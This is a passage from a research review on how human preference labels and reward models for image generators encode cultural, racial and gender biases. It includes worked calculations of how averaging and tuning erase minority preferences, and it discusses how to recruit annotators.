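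This rule can work against culturally specific prompts. Given the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", a generator that has seen few such ceremonies might badly distort 40 percent of its images with a sacred fire but only 10 percent of those without one. An annotator who expects a fire compares one image of each kind. If the match to the prompt came first, she would always choose the image with the fire. Under HPD v2's rule, she must reject that image whenever it is the only distorted one, which happens in 36 percent of pairs (0.4 × 0.9). An annotator who doesn't know the custom, and picks at random when the images look equally good, would reject it in 65 percent of pairs. A reward model trained on either annotator's choices would learn to give lower scores to images with the fire in some cases where it belongs.

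The rule makes sense because a badly distorted picture is of little use to anyone. ImageReward's guide also ranks fidelity and harmlessness above matching the prompt, but it makes an exception when one image matches clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. That exception would keep some of the pictures with a fire from being ranked lower for slight flaws.

Two automatic scores give a rough idea of what people preferred in each collection. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, measures how well a picture matches its prompt, while the LAION-Aesthetics predictor scores the picture alone. On HPD v2, the predictor matched annotators' choices 76.8 percent of the time and CLIP 65.1 percent. On Pick-a-Pic, CLIP matched users' choices 60.8 percent of the time, while the predictor's 56.8 percent was no better than chance. We would expect this if HPD v2's annotators put appearance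 first and Pick-a-Pic's users cared more about getting what they had asked for. But many of HPD v2's test images came from very weak generators and are easy to reject on looks alone, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

### Whose taste is in the LAION-Aesthetics predictor?

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor affects image generators at an earlier stage than most preference data. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used it to score billions of images from the web and put the higher-scoring ones in a separate collection. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that collection, so a low score could keep a picture out of the training data.

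Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor in two ways. First, they studied its scores for three sets of images: about 1.2 billion web images with English captions, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. They focused on images scoring at least 6.5 out of 10, a common threshold for high quality. Second, they reconstructed how LAION had made the predictor by examining a blog post, code, dataset records and the unlisted video, which they found through LAION's public Discord server.

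Only 177 of the museum's images reached the threshold of 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The web images were more likely than average to reach the threshold if their captions mentioned women, Hindus or Christians, and less likely if their captions mentioned men, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ+ people.

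Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze" that scores art by white, western tastes. In their data, though, the type of object seems to affect the score at least as much as its origin. The median score was 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department, 4.29. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of three-dimensional objects, whoever made them.

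The predictor's scores also differ sharply between western painters. It gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 works by Picasso. None of WikiArt's 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. Ma and colleagues noticed that it strongly favored oil paintings and retrained it before using it to select photographs. Whatever the cause, filtering training images with this predictor leaves a generator with few examples of traditions based mainly on carving, textiles or pattern.

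The ratings behind the predictor came from three places:

- About 60 percent of the images were entries in contests on DPChallenge, an English-language photography website. Its members rated them between 2002 and 2012, with a median of 201 votes per image.
- Another 34 percent were AI-generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts. The 50 most active supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings.
- The remaining 6 percent were images of logos, rated by 18 LAION volunteers.

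Most images in the last two groups had only one rating. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. He said in the video that he had chosen its design by looking at the results and had combined the three sources according to his "subjective taste". He also invited others to improve on his work.

DPChallenge members judged how good a photograph was for a contest with a set theme, such as skyscapes, while the AI enthusiasts and the LAION volunteers rated images without a theme. A photograph that scored 6 in a contest about fear did fairly well among frightening photographs, but an AI enthusiast who gave a picture a 6 quite liked it. The predictor learned from both kinds of score as if they measured the same thing. Earlier researchers had found that photographs in contests on negative themes received lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to mark down grim subjects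 however well they were photographed.

LAION also discarded evidence of disagreement by training the predictor only on average votes. The contest data include the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the researchers who collected the data found that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional.

Nobody surveyed the raters' nationalities. Taylor and colleagues infer that they were mostly Western from the website's language and who had internet access at the time. The creator of the AI-generated set also assumed that most of its raters lived in the United States and Europe. Both are plausible, but we can't tell from them how many raters came from elsewhere or whether those people voted differently.

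### Labels for models that describe images

People have also labelled answers about images, but often for the narrower purpose of catching hallucinations, which are claims about things that aren't in the picture. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists several human-labelled datasets that target them. For one of these, LLaVA-RLHF, crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that the crowdworkers had to favour the answer that fitted the image better and contained less invented content.

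This question mostly concerns recognition, the first step in reading a picture. "A man joins his thumb and forefinger" is a safe description because anyone can check it. "He is insulting someone" may be correct in Brazil, but an annotator who doesn't know the insult could reject it as made up. Data from such judgments may teach a model to describe gestures without explaining them.

Newer collections cover a wider range of material. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents 120,000 comparisons made by people, covering images, video and safety. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines judgments by people and AI models in a set of 200,000 items that also includes text and sound. Annotators scored answers on qualities such as how closely they followed the prompt and how informative they were.

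Ji and colleagues tested agreement by having ten annotators compare 100 pairs for each kind of task. Agreement was 73.2 percent for text alone, 62.5 percent for answers about images, and 63.2 percent for generated images. When the process included written criticism and suggestions, agreement rose to 70.5 percent for answers about images and 69.2 percent for generated images. Explaining a choice may make people more careful. For cultural questions, the explanations could be more valuable than the added agreement, because a developer can learn the reason for a choice from a comment like "the gesture is rude" but not from a score.

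*VLFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, instead of human annotators to rate answers from 12 vision-language models. This cost less than paying people. On a sample, GPT-4V's preferences matched those of human annotators 76 percent of the time on average.

An average like this can hide large differences between groups. If 80 percent of the human judgments came from one country and 20 percent from another, GPT-4V could match the first group 80 percent of the time and the second only 60 percent, and the average would still be 76 percent. An AI labeller also has no nationality to record. It learned its conventions from training data whose cultural mix outsiders can't check, and it applies them to every item. A human pool with the same majority view would at least include some people who disagreed.

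Some preference datasets are built without anyone comparing answers. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* describes POVID, whose designers made the "rejected" answers by corrupting good ones. The preferences therefore come entirely from the designers.

### What nobody recorded

The four image collections don't link choices to a country, language or ethnicity, so we can't tell whether Pick-a-Pic had any Turkish users or, if it did, whether they avoided the circle gesture. We also can't calculate a Group Association Index by country for any of the four collections, or give more weight to a country that supplied few labels.

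Wu and colleagues report that 32 of their 57 contractors were women and 50 were under 35. Ma and colleagues report that 56 percent of their annotators were women and 89 percent were aged 18 to 40. These figures describe each pool as a whole. HPD v2 doesn't show which annotator made which choice, so researchers can't use it to compare even men's and women's choices. Its test set has rankings from ten people for each group of images, which makes disagreement visible, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually hard to tell carelessness from a different standard of beauty.

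Pick-a-Pic allows more analysis because its anonymous IDs link each user's choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) selected the 631 users with the most comparisons and used their past choices to predict new ones. Such a method could show that a user consistently avoids pictures with a certain gesture, but not whether she learned this from her culture.

Guessing a model's biases from its annotators' likely country is risky too. In the test by Abdel Magid and colleagues, the reward models ImageReward and HPS made many images of Black people look White, yet both learned from labels probably made largely in China.

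There are good reasons to record less about annotators. Pick-a-Pic's histories contain everything a user typed, which can be personal, and adding the user's age, religion and home town might reveal who they are. HPD v2 had only seven annotators aged 35 or over, so a few more details could identify one of them. Group labels can also encourage stereotypes. If a dataset shows that Indian annotators prefer wedding pictures with a sacred fire, a developer may add a fire to every Indian user's wedding pictures, including those of the couple in Chennai who married without one.

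Comparing groups is also expensive, because enough people from each group must judge the same pictures, as in DIVE. HPD v2's training data contains 107,515 sets of images, each ranked by one person. If five people from each of five countries had ranked every set, the dataset would have required about 2.7 million rankings.

These are strong reasons not to publish detailed profiles or collect every label from every group, but they don't justify leaving out the country where a whole pool of annotators lives. Wu and colleagues published the ages, education and hourly pay of their 57 annotators, and adding where they lived probably wouldn't have identified anyone.

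## What happens to a minority's reading when labels are averaged?

Developers who train on the large image datasets combine the choices of groups that nobody can tell apart. A calculation shows how much of a minority's reading remains after the choices are combined.

Call the picture of the wedding guest making the circle gesture x, and the picture of the guest holding a glass y. Suppose 70 percent of annotators take the circle to mean "perfect" and choose x nine times in ten. The other 30 percent take it as an insult and choose y nine times in ten. The exceptions in both groups are slips. If everyone judges equally many pairs, the pooled share for x is

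0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Many projects collect three labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three annotators drawn at random, each with a 66 percent chance of choosing x, x wins the vote 73 percent of the time (0.66³ + 3 × 0.66² × 0.34). With five annotators it wins 78 percent of the time, and with nineteen more than 90 percent. Developers pay for extra annotators to cancel careless clicks, but a majority vote also cancels the consistent choice of the 30 percent minority.

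The Bradley-Terry rule converts the pooled share into a reward difference of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. Fitting the two groups separately would give gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions. Training on the majority vote of three annotators would widen the pooled gap to 1.0.

### How tuning widens a small lead

A gap of 0.66 still reflects the fact that a third of the choices went to y. Most of that information disappears when the developer tunes a generator to earn high rewards. The usual method maximises

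average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, also called the reference model. The number β sets how much this drift counts against the reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the known solution to this problem:

tuned probability of an image = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

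Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two images, so tuning multiplies the odds of x against y by exp(gap / β). The gap is ln(0.66/0.34), so this factor is 0.66/0.34 raised to the power 1/β, or about 1.94 when β is 1. If the generator starts with equal odds, the tuned model then makes 1.94 of x for each y, which matches the pooled share of 66 percent. If β is 0.1, it makes 1.94¹⁰, or about 760, of x for each y.

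The last three columns of the table give the chance that a user would prefer the image they received to the other one, assuming users have the same tastes as the annotators.

| β | Images of x for each y | 70 percent group | 30 percent group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 63% | 37% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 73% | 27% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 87% | 13% | 65% |
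| 0.1 | 760 | 90% | 10% | 66% |

Dropping y scores best on the average in the last column, and reproducing the pooled share scores poorly. A developer who follows the data can therefore improve the average while leaving the minority with an image they reject nine times in ten. Changing β only raises one group's satisfaction by lowering the other's, because the generator has no information about who is asking.

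These figures rest on the assumptions that the reward model has learned the pooled share exactly and that tuning has reached its mathematical optimum, which real training only approaches. Multiplying every reward and β by ten would produce the same tuned model, so how strongly a β of 0.1 restrains tuning depends on the scale of a project's rewards. Because a generator rarely makes the same image twice, x and y have to stand for two kinds of image, guests with the gesture and guests without it.

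The least realistic assumption is that the generator starts out equally likely to produce x and y. Xiao and colleagues point out that tuning reproduces the annotators' shares only if this holds and β is 1. If the generator starts with nine of x for each y, tuning with a β of 1 gives 17 of x for each y. If it starts with nine of y for each x, a β of 1 leaves more than four of y for each x, but a β of 0.1 still gives 84 of x for each y. If the generator never produces y, tuning won't make it start, whatever the annotators chose.

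In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the minority's preference practically vanishes from the output. They cite earlier work in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99 percent. In their own tests, the starting model usually gave one of two answers a much higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer answers have much lower probabilities. That explanation wouldn't apply to images of a fixed size, but image generators can collapse too. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite reports of heavily tuned generators that turned different starting noise into the same high-scoring image.

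*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring output. A weak penalty comes close to this, and so can a strong one if the developer tunes the model repeatedly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of tuning, each using the previous result as its reference, have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. Ten rounds with a β of 1 would therefore end at the same 760 to 1 as one round with a β of 0.1.

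Selecting among finished images has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper about chatbots, treats this kind of selection and KL-regularised training as two ways of shifting a model's output toward high rewards. If a developer generates four images and shows the one with the highest score, the user sees y only when all four are y. If each image is equally likely to be x or y, this happens once in 16 times, or once in 1,024 with ten images. The size of the lead doesn't matter here, so a pooled share of 51 percent for x would make y as rare as 66 percent would.

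### What comparisons can't reveal about hidden groups

With only two images, as in the example so far, the majority always wins, but with more images it may not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as an annotator's group. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained by the Bradley-Terry rule ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of choices it wins against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

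Suppose the generator also made two clumsy drawings of the guest with the glass. Both groups prefer y to either of them nine times in ten, and both feel the same about x against any glass picture as they did about x against y. The Borda counts are then

x: (0.66 + 0.66 + 0.66) / 3 = 0.66

y: (0.34 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.71

The reward model would now score y above x, even though x is still chosen in 66 percent of direct comparisons between them. Two clumsy drawings of the circle gesture would have helped x instead. Whether the minority's choice scores highest can therefore depend on which other images the generator produced.

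The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 70 percent group pretended to prefer the clumsy drawings to y, y's count would fall to 0.34 and x would rank first again. A paid annotator who sees one pair at a time could hardly plan this, but an organised group of users on a public voting site might.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose getting x instead of y gives each person in the 70 percent group 1 unit of pleasure and takes away 10 units from each person in the 30 percent group. On average, x is worse by 2.3 units (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10). If each person in the smaller group lost only 1 unit, x would be better by 0.4. People could make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit, however much data it has.

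Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices would give this information low scores, although the poorer students need it badly. The researchers don't consider average benefit a perfect standard either, because it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

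Averaging is safer when disagreement is only random noise that affects every option in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fitted scores then usually rank options by average benefit. Disagreement over a gesture that insults 30 percent of annotators doesn't meet this condition, because it is concentrated on the pictures that contain the gesture.

They also measured the effect of merging labels in a real dataset of chatbot answers. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 percent of these prompts, compared with 25.1 percent for a model trained on all the labels. The two sets of labels reflected different questions rather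 than different cultures, but in either case the reward model is trained without information about which set a label belongs to. HPSv3's mixture of datasets may cause the same problem.

### What audits of reward models have found

Without group labels, auditors of image reward models can't measure a minority's loss directly. Instead, they examine the models' scores or the output of a generator steered by those scores.

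Abdel Magid and colleagues found some of the largest effects. After their noise adjustments, a classifier labelled more than 80 percent of Black subjects as White. To get the original images, they had first searched for noise that would make a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" produce, for example, an Asian woman. Across all non-White groups, the share that changed to White averaged 89.2 percent with HPS and 76.1 percent with ImageReward, while White subjects nearly always stayed White.

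When the team adjusted the noise to lower the score instead of raising it, more of the non-White subjects kept their apparent race. The direction of the score therefore matters, and a tendency for any adjustment to pull unusual noise back toward the generator's default, which is often a White person, would not fully explain the changes in apparent race.

The team also scored matched sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave White subjects the highest average rank and Asian subjects the lowest, even when the prompt was a negative word such as "dishonest". The annotators for both models probably worked largely in China, so a preference for faces like their own is unlikely to explain this ranking.

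In their study of attractive faces, Mannering and colleagues found that raising an image's score could make it match the user's prompt less well. They gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise to raise the score from HPSv2.1, a later version of HPS. A separate model rated the attractiveness of the results from 0 to 1. For one generator, PixArt-α, the average rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

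Steering by the score also changed who appeared in the pictures. In a smaller test with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The team also fine-tuned a face generator with PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic. The faces again became younger and more feminine, and many non-White faces became White.

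Mannering and colleagues have some evidence that these tastes came from preference data. They edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and compared the strength of each edit with the change in score. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with score changes, at 0.49 to 0.68, in four of the five reward models trained on people's choices between images. Neither CLIP nor the LAION-Aesthetics predictor showed this pattern. The edits may also have changed other things, such as image quality. On unedited photographs, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score was weaker, at 0.35. The study didn't compare raters from different countries, so it can't show whether the preference is cultural or widely shared.

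### From image labels to generated videos

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced bias from image preferences to reward models to generated videos. They began with pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. Annotators favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPD v2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

The reward models mostly favored the same gender as their training data. Cai and colleagues made pictures of men and women doing 42 activities and compared the scores each model gave them. HPSv2.0, trained on HPD v2, scored men higher by 0.60 standard deviations. PickScore scored women higher by 0.12, and HPSv2.1 by 0.10. The team then used each model to tune the same video generator. They also trained two reward models on artificial labels, one on labels where men won every man-woman pair and one on labels where women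 did.

The table shows the shares of men and of White people in the resulting videos, calculated from the published bias scores. The prompts used to measure the share of men named an ethnicity but no gender, while those used to measure the share of White people asked only for "a person".

| Reward model used for tuning | Score for men minus score for women | Videos showing men | Videos showing White people |
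|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Artificial, men always win | +1.53 | 98% | Not given |
| Artificial, women always win | −0.74 | 65% | Not given |

The direction of the gender bias in the scores predicted the direction of the change in the videos every time, but the size of the bias didn't predict the size of the change. HPSv2.1 had a much smaller preference for women than the artificial model did, yet it changed the videos slightly more. Something besides the measured bias must affect the result, such as how each model scores realism or movement.

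Cai and colleagues conclude that HPSv2.1 made the videos more balanced for White people, but this seems to result from how they measured balance. Their published scores are consistent with a comparison against an equal split among only the groups that appeared, and the number of those groups fell from four to two after tuning. The implied share of White people rose from 89 to 93 percent. These figures are less certain than those for gender because the models' classifications of the videos matched people's less closely for ethnicity.

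### Fidelity as a rival explanation

A score can favour one group even if nobody preferred that group, for instance if it rewards technical quality and the generator draws some people better than others. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested this by changing only the lightness of the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. The study used seven versions of each photograph, from darker to lighter, and scored them with the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.

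Scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore peaked near the original photograph and fell as the skin was made lighter or darker. A preference for lighter skin would have made them rise steadily from the darkest version to the lightest. Xu then applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, which lowered the scores by about the same amount. These two scorers therefore seem to react more to the alteration of a photograph than to skin colour. This agrees with Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that the LAION predictor measures photorealism.

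The same test on generated faces would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin in those images. Choosing the best of four images shifted the selection by about one step on a six-step scale of skin types, but the shift disappeared on real photographs. Xu attributes the difference to other features that the generator changes along with skin tone. Any audit that relies on generated images, including those by Abdel Magid and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, may have the same problem.

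Xu's results don't explain the change from Black to White subjects. That finding concerned ImageReward and HPS, the two scorers for which Xu found no clear preference for fidelity. HPSv2 barely reacted to the changes in lightness, and ImageReward's response was too weak to interpret. Apparent race also depends on hair and facial features, which Xu did not alter, and Xu states that the results neither confirm nor refute the earlier findings. The fidelity explanation is therefore well supported for two other scorers and for changes in lightness, and the evidence that HPS and ImageReward favour White subjects still stands.

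### Why the audits can't single out the annotators' culture

Even a real bias in a reward model may come from a source other than the annotators' culture, such as the underlying vision model. CLIP hasn't been through preference training, but when Abdel Magid and colleagues used its score to adjust images, 36.2 percent of the non-White subjects became White. HPS started from a version of CLIP, so part of its bias may come from CLIP. But subtracting 36.2 from HPS's 89.2 percent wouldn't give the annotators' share, because even unbiased preference training could strengthen an existing tendency. ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP, for which the audit gives no such baseline.

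The generators that made the training images are another possible cause. Suppose one of them distorts 30 percent of its pictures of Black doctors and 10 percent of its pictures of White doctors. Annotators with no racial preference compare one picture of each, reject a picture if it is the only distorted one, and otherwise choose at random. They would still pick the White doctor 60 percent of the time. A reward model that is bad at detecting distortions might learn to use race instead. Tuning with a β of 0.1 could then turn this 60 percent into 58 White doctors for every Black one.

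If most prompts for "a beautiful portrait" came with pictures of young White women, the reward model would also have little evidence about how people judge other beautiful portraits. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scores for occupations tended to follow employment statistics, with women scoring higher in jobs that many women do. Annotators may have chosen what they expected to see, but a vision model could also have learned the association from web captions.

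The measurements add some uncertainty because Abdel Magid and colleagues classified race with CLIP, the same family of models that HPS comes from. Adjusting an image to raise its HPS score could therefore move it toward what CLIP classifies as a White person by more than a human viewer would notice. The paper's published examples show visible changes, but they can't confirm the percentages.

The label-flipping test by Cai and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels. Its two artificial reward models started from the same model and trained on the same 2.94 million man-woman pairs, differing only in which gender was labeled as preferred. The generated videos shifted toward the preferred gender, so labels alone can cause a large bias. But a rule assigned those labels, which made them more consistent than real annotators' labels. The test also doesn't show where annotators'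 preferences come from.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would replace the artificial labels with labels from annotators in Turkey and the United States. The two groups would be matched for age and gender and would judge the same pairs of pictures under the same instructions. The pictures should include real photographs, and the generated ones should have no obvious distortions. Some pairs would contain the circle gesture, and others would show people of different races in the same role.

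The researchers would split each country's annotators into random halves and train one reward model on each half, starting each from the same vision model. They would then tune the same generator with each of the four reward models, using the same β. Differences between the two models from the same country would show how much results vary by chance. If the Turkish and American models differed by clearly more than this, the difference would have to come from the annotators. Follow-up questions about the gesture could then show whether its meaning was the reason.

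All four models might also turn Black subjects White to the same extent. That would rule out a difference between the two countries as the cause, but annotators in both could still share the preference. A fifth model could be trained on coin tosses instead of people's choices, so that any change it produced would come from the vision model or the tuning process. Repeating the experiment with another vision model, and with training images from another generator, would show how much each contributes.

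A sixth reward model, trained on a mixture of 70 percent American and 30 percent Turkish labels, would test the effect of averaging. Suppose the American annotators mostly chose the guest making the circle and the Turkish annotators mostly chose the guest with the glass. If the generator tuned on the mixture drew the circle about as often as the one tuned on American labels alone, the Turkish annotators' choices would have had almost no effect on what users see.

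## How should annotators be recruited and questioned so that different readings survive?

To train separate reward models on Turkish and American choices, researchers would need labels from enough people in each country and a record of who gave which answer. Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and the two HPD collections don't provide this. Anyone collecting new labels has to choose the groups, the number of people in each, the images, the language, the questions, and how much to publish. No training method can recover a reading lost through one of these choices.

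### Choosing the groups

Country is the easiest way to group annotators, and it works for a gesture whose meaning changes at a border, but it is too broad for many pictures. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held separate workshops for people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. One object they discussed was the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat from Kerala that few people in neighbouring Tamil Nadu would know well. In a third set of workshops, blind and partially sighted people in the United Kingdom objected to pictures of guide canes that looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use.

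Local researchers can help find the divisions that matter. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) relied on partners in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to choose a varied set of 37 participants. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. A participant from Kashmir said that a generator that adds Muslim women for diversity is only showing the majority where she comes from. In the Pakistani workshop, someone from Skardu described ten days of Nauroz celebrations with egg-breaking contests, while another participant had never heard of anyone celebrating the holiday in Lahore or Karachi.

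A project also needs a rule for who belongs to a group. *Jury Duty* (2026) required its ten annotators to identify with the culture, speak its language fluently and spend at least ten hours a week on the country's social media. This rule excludes people who have lost touch with the country, but also many older people. The study recruited only people aged 24 to 30, to avoid mixing generations.

Entry tests can narrow a group further. For NORMVIZ, Yerukola and colleagues accepted only people who gave the "known" answers for at least four of five pairs of images. A test about norms may turn away someone whose family does things differently, although their choice of unambiguous pairs reduces that risk. It is safer to test attention, for instance by asking how many people are in a picture.

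### Annotators inside and outside the region

People from outside a culture can also judge pictures of it. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compared insiders and outsiders in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The study used real photographs from each region and images that two generators made from prompts such as "car in Africa". The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts, which exist in all three regions.

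For 6,600 single images, annotators said whether the object was there, which regions had similar objects, and which had similar backgrounds. For 15,300 sets of three images, they chose which of two was more like the third and which was more appealing. Each item had one annotator from each region, which gave over 65,000 annotations in total. After quality checks, the data came from 20 people in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia.

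Insiders were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs as typical of their region. They often accepted pictures with few distinctive features, such as a plain bag or a dog on an ordinary street. Outsiders more often accepted exaggerated pictures, such as rural scenes with poor infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia, or plates of saucy pasta for Europe. In a follow-up survey with 23 responses, an annotator in Southeast Asia said they looked for "classy or elegant" places when judging Europe, and one in Europe said they looked for undeveloped houses when judging Africa.

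Annotators in different regions agreed less about which picture was more appealing than about which two looked alike. They sometimes disagreed even about whether the object was in the picture. Annotators in Southeast Asia rejected some generated storefronts that others accepted, and some annotators didn't recognise cooking pots in real photographs from their own region. Hall and colleagues removed the work of people who often failed to recognise objects in real photographs. This rule filters out careless work, but it may also have excluded a few people with a narrower idea of what counts as a cooking pot.

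Hall and colleagues recommend recruiting people both inside and outside the region, because a picture that only outsiders find typical is probably a stereotype. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study thought outsiders would give worse evaluations because they mistake stereotypes for accurate pictures. These views are compatible if developers keep outsiders' answers separate from insiders' and use them only to learn what outsiders believe. With one annotator from each of three regions, every picture of Africa has one insider and two outsiders, so the outsiders could always outvote the insider. Hall and colleagues also advise against majority votes.

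One annotator per region is too few to show whether a disagreement about a particular image is regional. Suppose 60 percent of people in both Africa and Europe find a picture typical of Africa. Two annotators, one from each region, would still disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If 60 percent found it typical in one region and 40 percent in the other, they would disagree 52 percent of the time. Averages over thousands of images are more informative, but here they depend on about 20 people per region, some of whom did hundreds of tasks and others fewer than ten. "Africa" combined Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, so an annotator in Cairo counted as an insider for a picture of Lagos.

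### How many people per group?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether one picture bothers more people in Turkey than in the United States, and the true shares are 60 and 40 percent. The usual standard is a test that would detect this difference 80 percent of the time (its power), and would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time if there were none (its significance level). The number of people needed in each country is then

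n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a difference between 55 and 45 percent would take about 390 people per country, and detecting one between 70 and 30 percent would take about 21. With five people per country, an exact test would detect the difference between 60 and 40 percent about one time in 20.

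Small panels can detect a complete split. If all five annotators in one country object and all five in another don't, as with the OK sign in Turkey and Argentina, a split that extreme would occur by chance only 0.8 percent of the time. But a developer who tests 1,000 pictures at the 5 percent level would expect about 50 false alarms even if the countries were identical. A simple correction for this would raise the number of people needed from 94 to about 290.

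Most datasets are therefore too small to show how two groups differ on a particular image, unless the difference is very large. They can still support claims about how groups differ on average over many images. For those, the number of people matters as well as the number of answers, because a strict annotator is strict about every picture. A standard formula adjusts for this:

effective answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

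Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers to different pictures. If ρ is 0.1 and 20 people judge 50 pictures each, their 1,000 answers are worth about 170 independent ones, but if 200 people judge five pictures each, the total is worth about 710. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), a study of ratings of computer-written summaries, also found that statistical power drops sharply when only a few annotators take part.

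Comparing two AI models against human judgments can also require more raters per item than the usual three to five. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated such comparisons with existing ratings of text in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. On D3CODE and a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, measures that use the full spread of answers worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per item. For social media comments, one to ten were often enough. In a separate simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that one such measure needed at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items.

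A pilot can help a developer choose the panel size. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends drawing 100 random panels of each size, starting at three raters, from the pilot data and calculating agreement for each panel. A size is large enough to give a stable agreement figure when the figure stops varying much from draw to draw. A developer who wants to compare two countries on one picture would still need the larger numbers above.

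### Choosing the images

If researchers write all the prompts, they will miss scenes they don't know about. Qadri and colleagues asked participants to write their own, for example about Punjabi women outside Lahore's Wazir Khan Mosque. The participants could then judge pictures of places and people they knew. But this means each group judges different pictures. To compare groups, a project could collect prompts from all of them and then show every picture to everyone.

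Adding real photographs shows how people respond when the generator can't be at fault. If insiders reject a real photograph of a cooking pot, their standards may differ from the photographer's. A project also needs a random sample of ordinary generated images to estimate how often people disagree. Images chosen because they are likely to divide people belong in a separate set, so that they don't inflate the estimate.

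Removing disputed material can erase a minority's reading before training begins. Johnson and colleagues turned the workshop discussions into checklists for judging pictures and left out points on which participants strongly disagreed. One was whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. In Britain, red bands on a white cane can mean its user is also deaf, so this detail may have mattered to some people. For 33 percent of the workshop images, participants disagreed about whether they were suitable to show to the public. A dataset could keep the disputed points and mark them as such.

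### The language of the form

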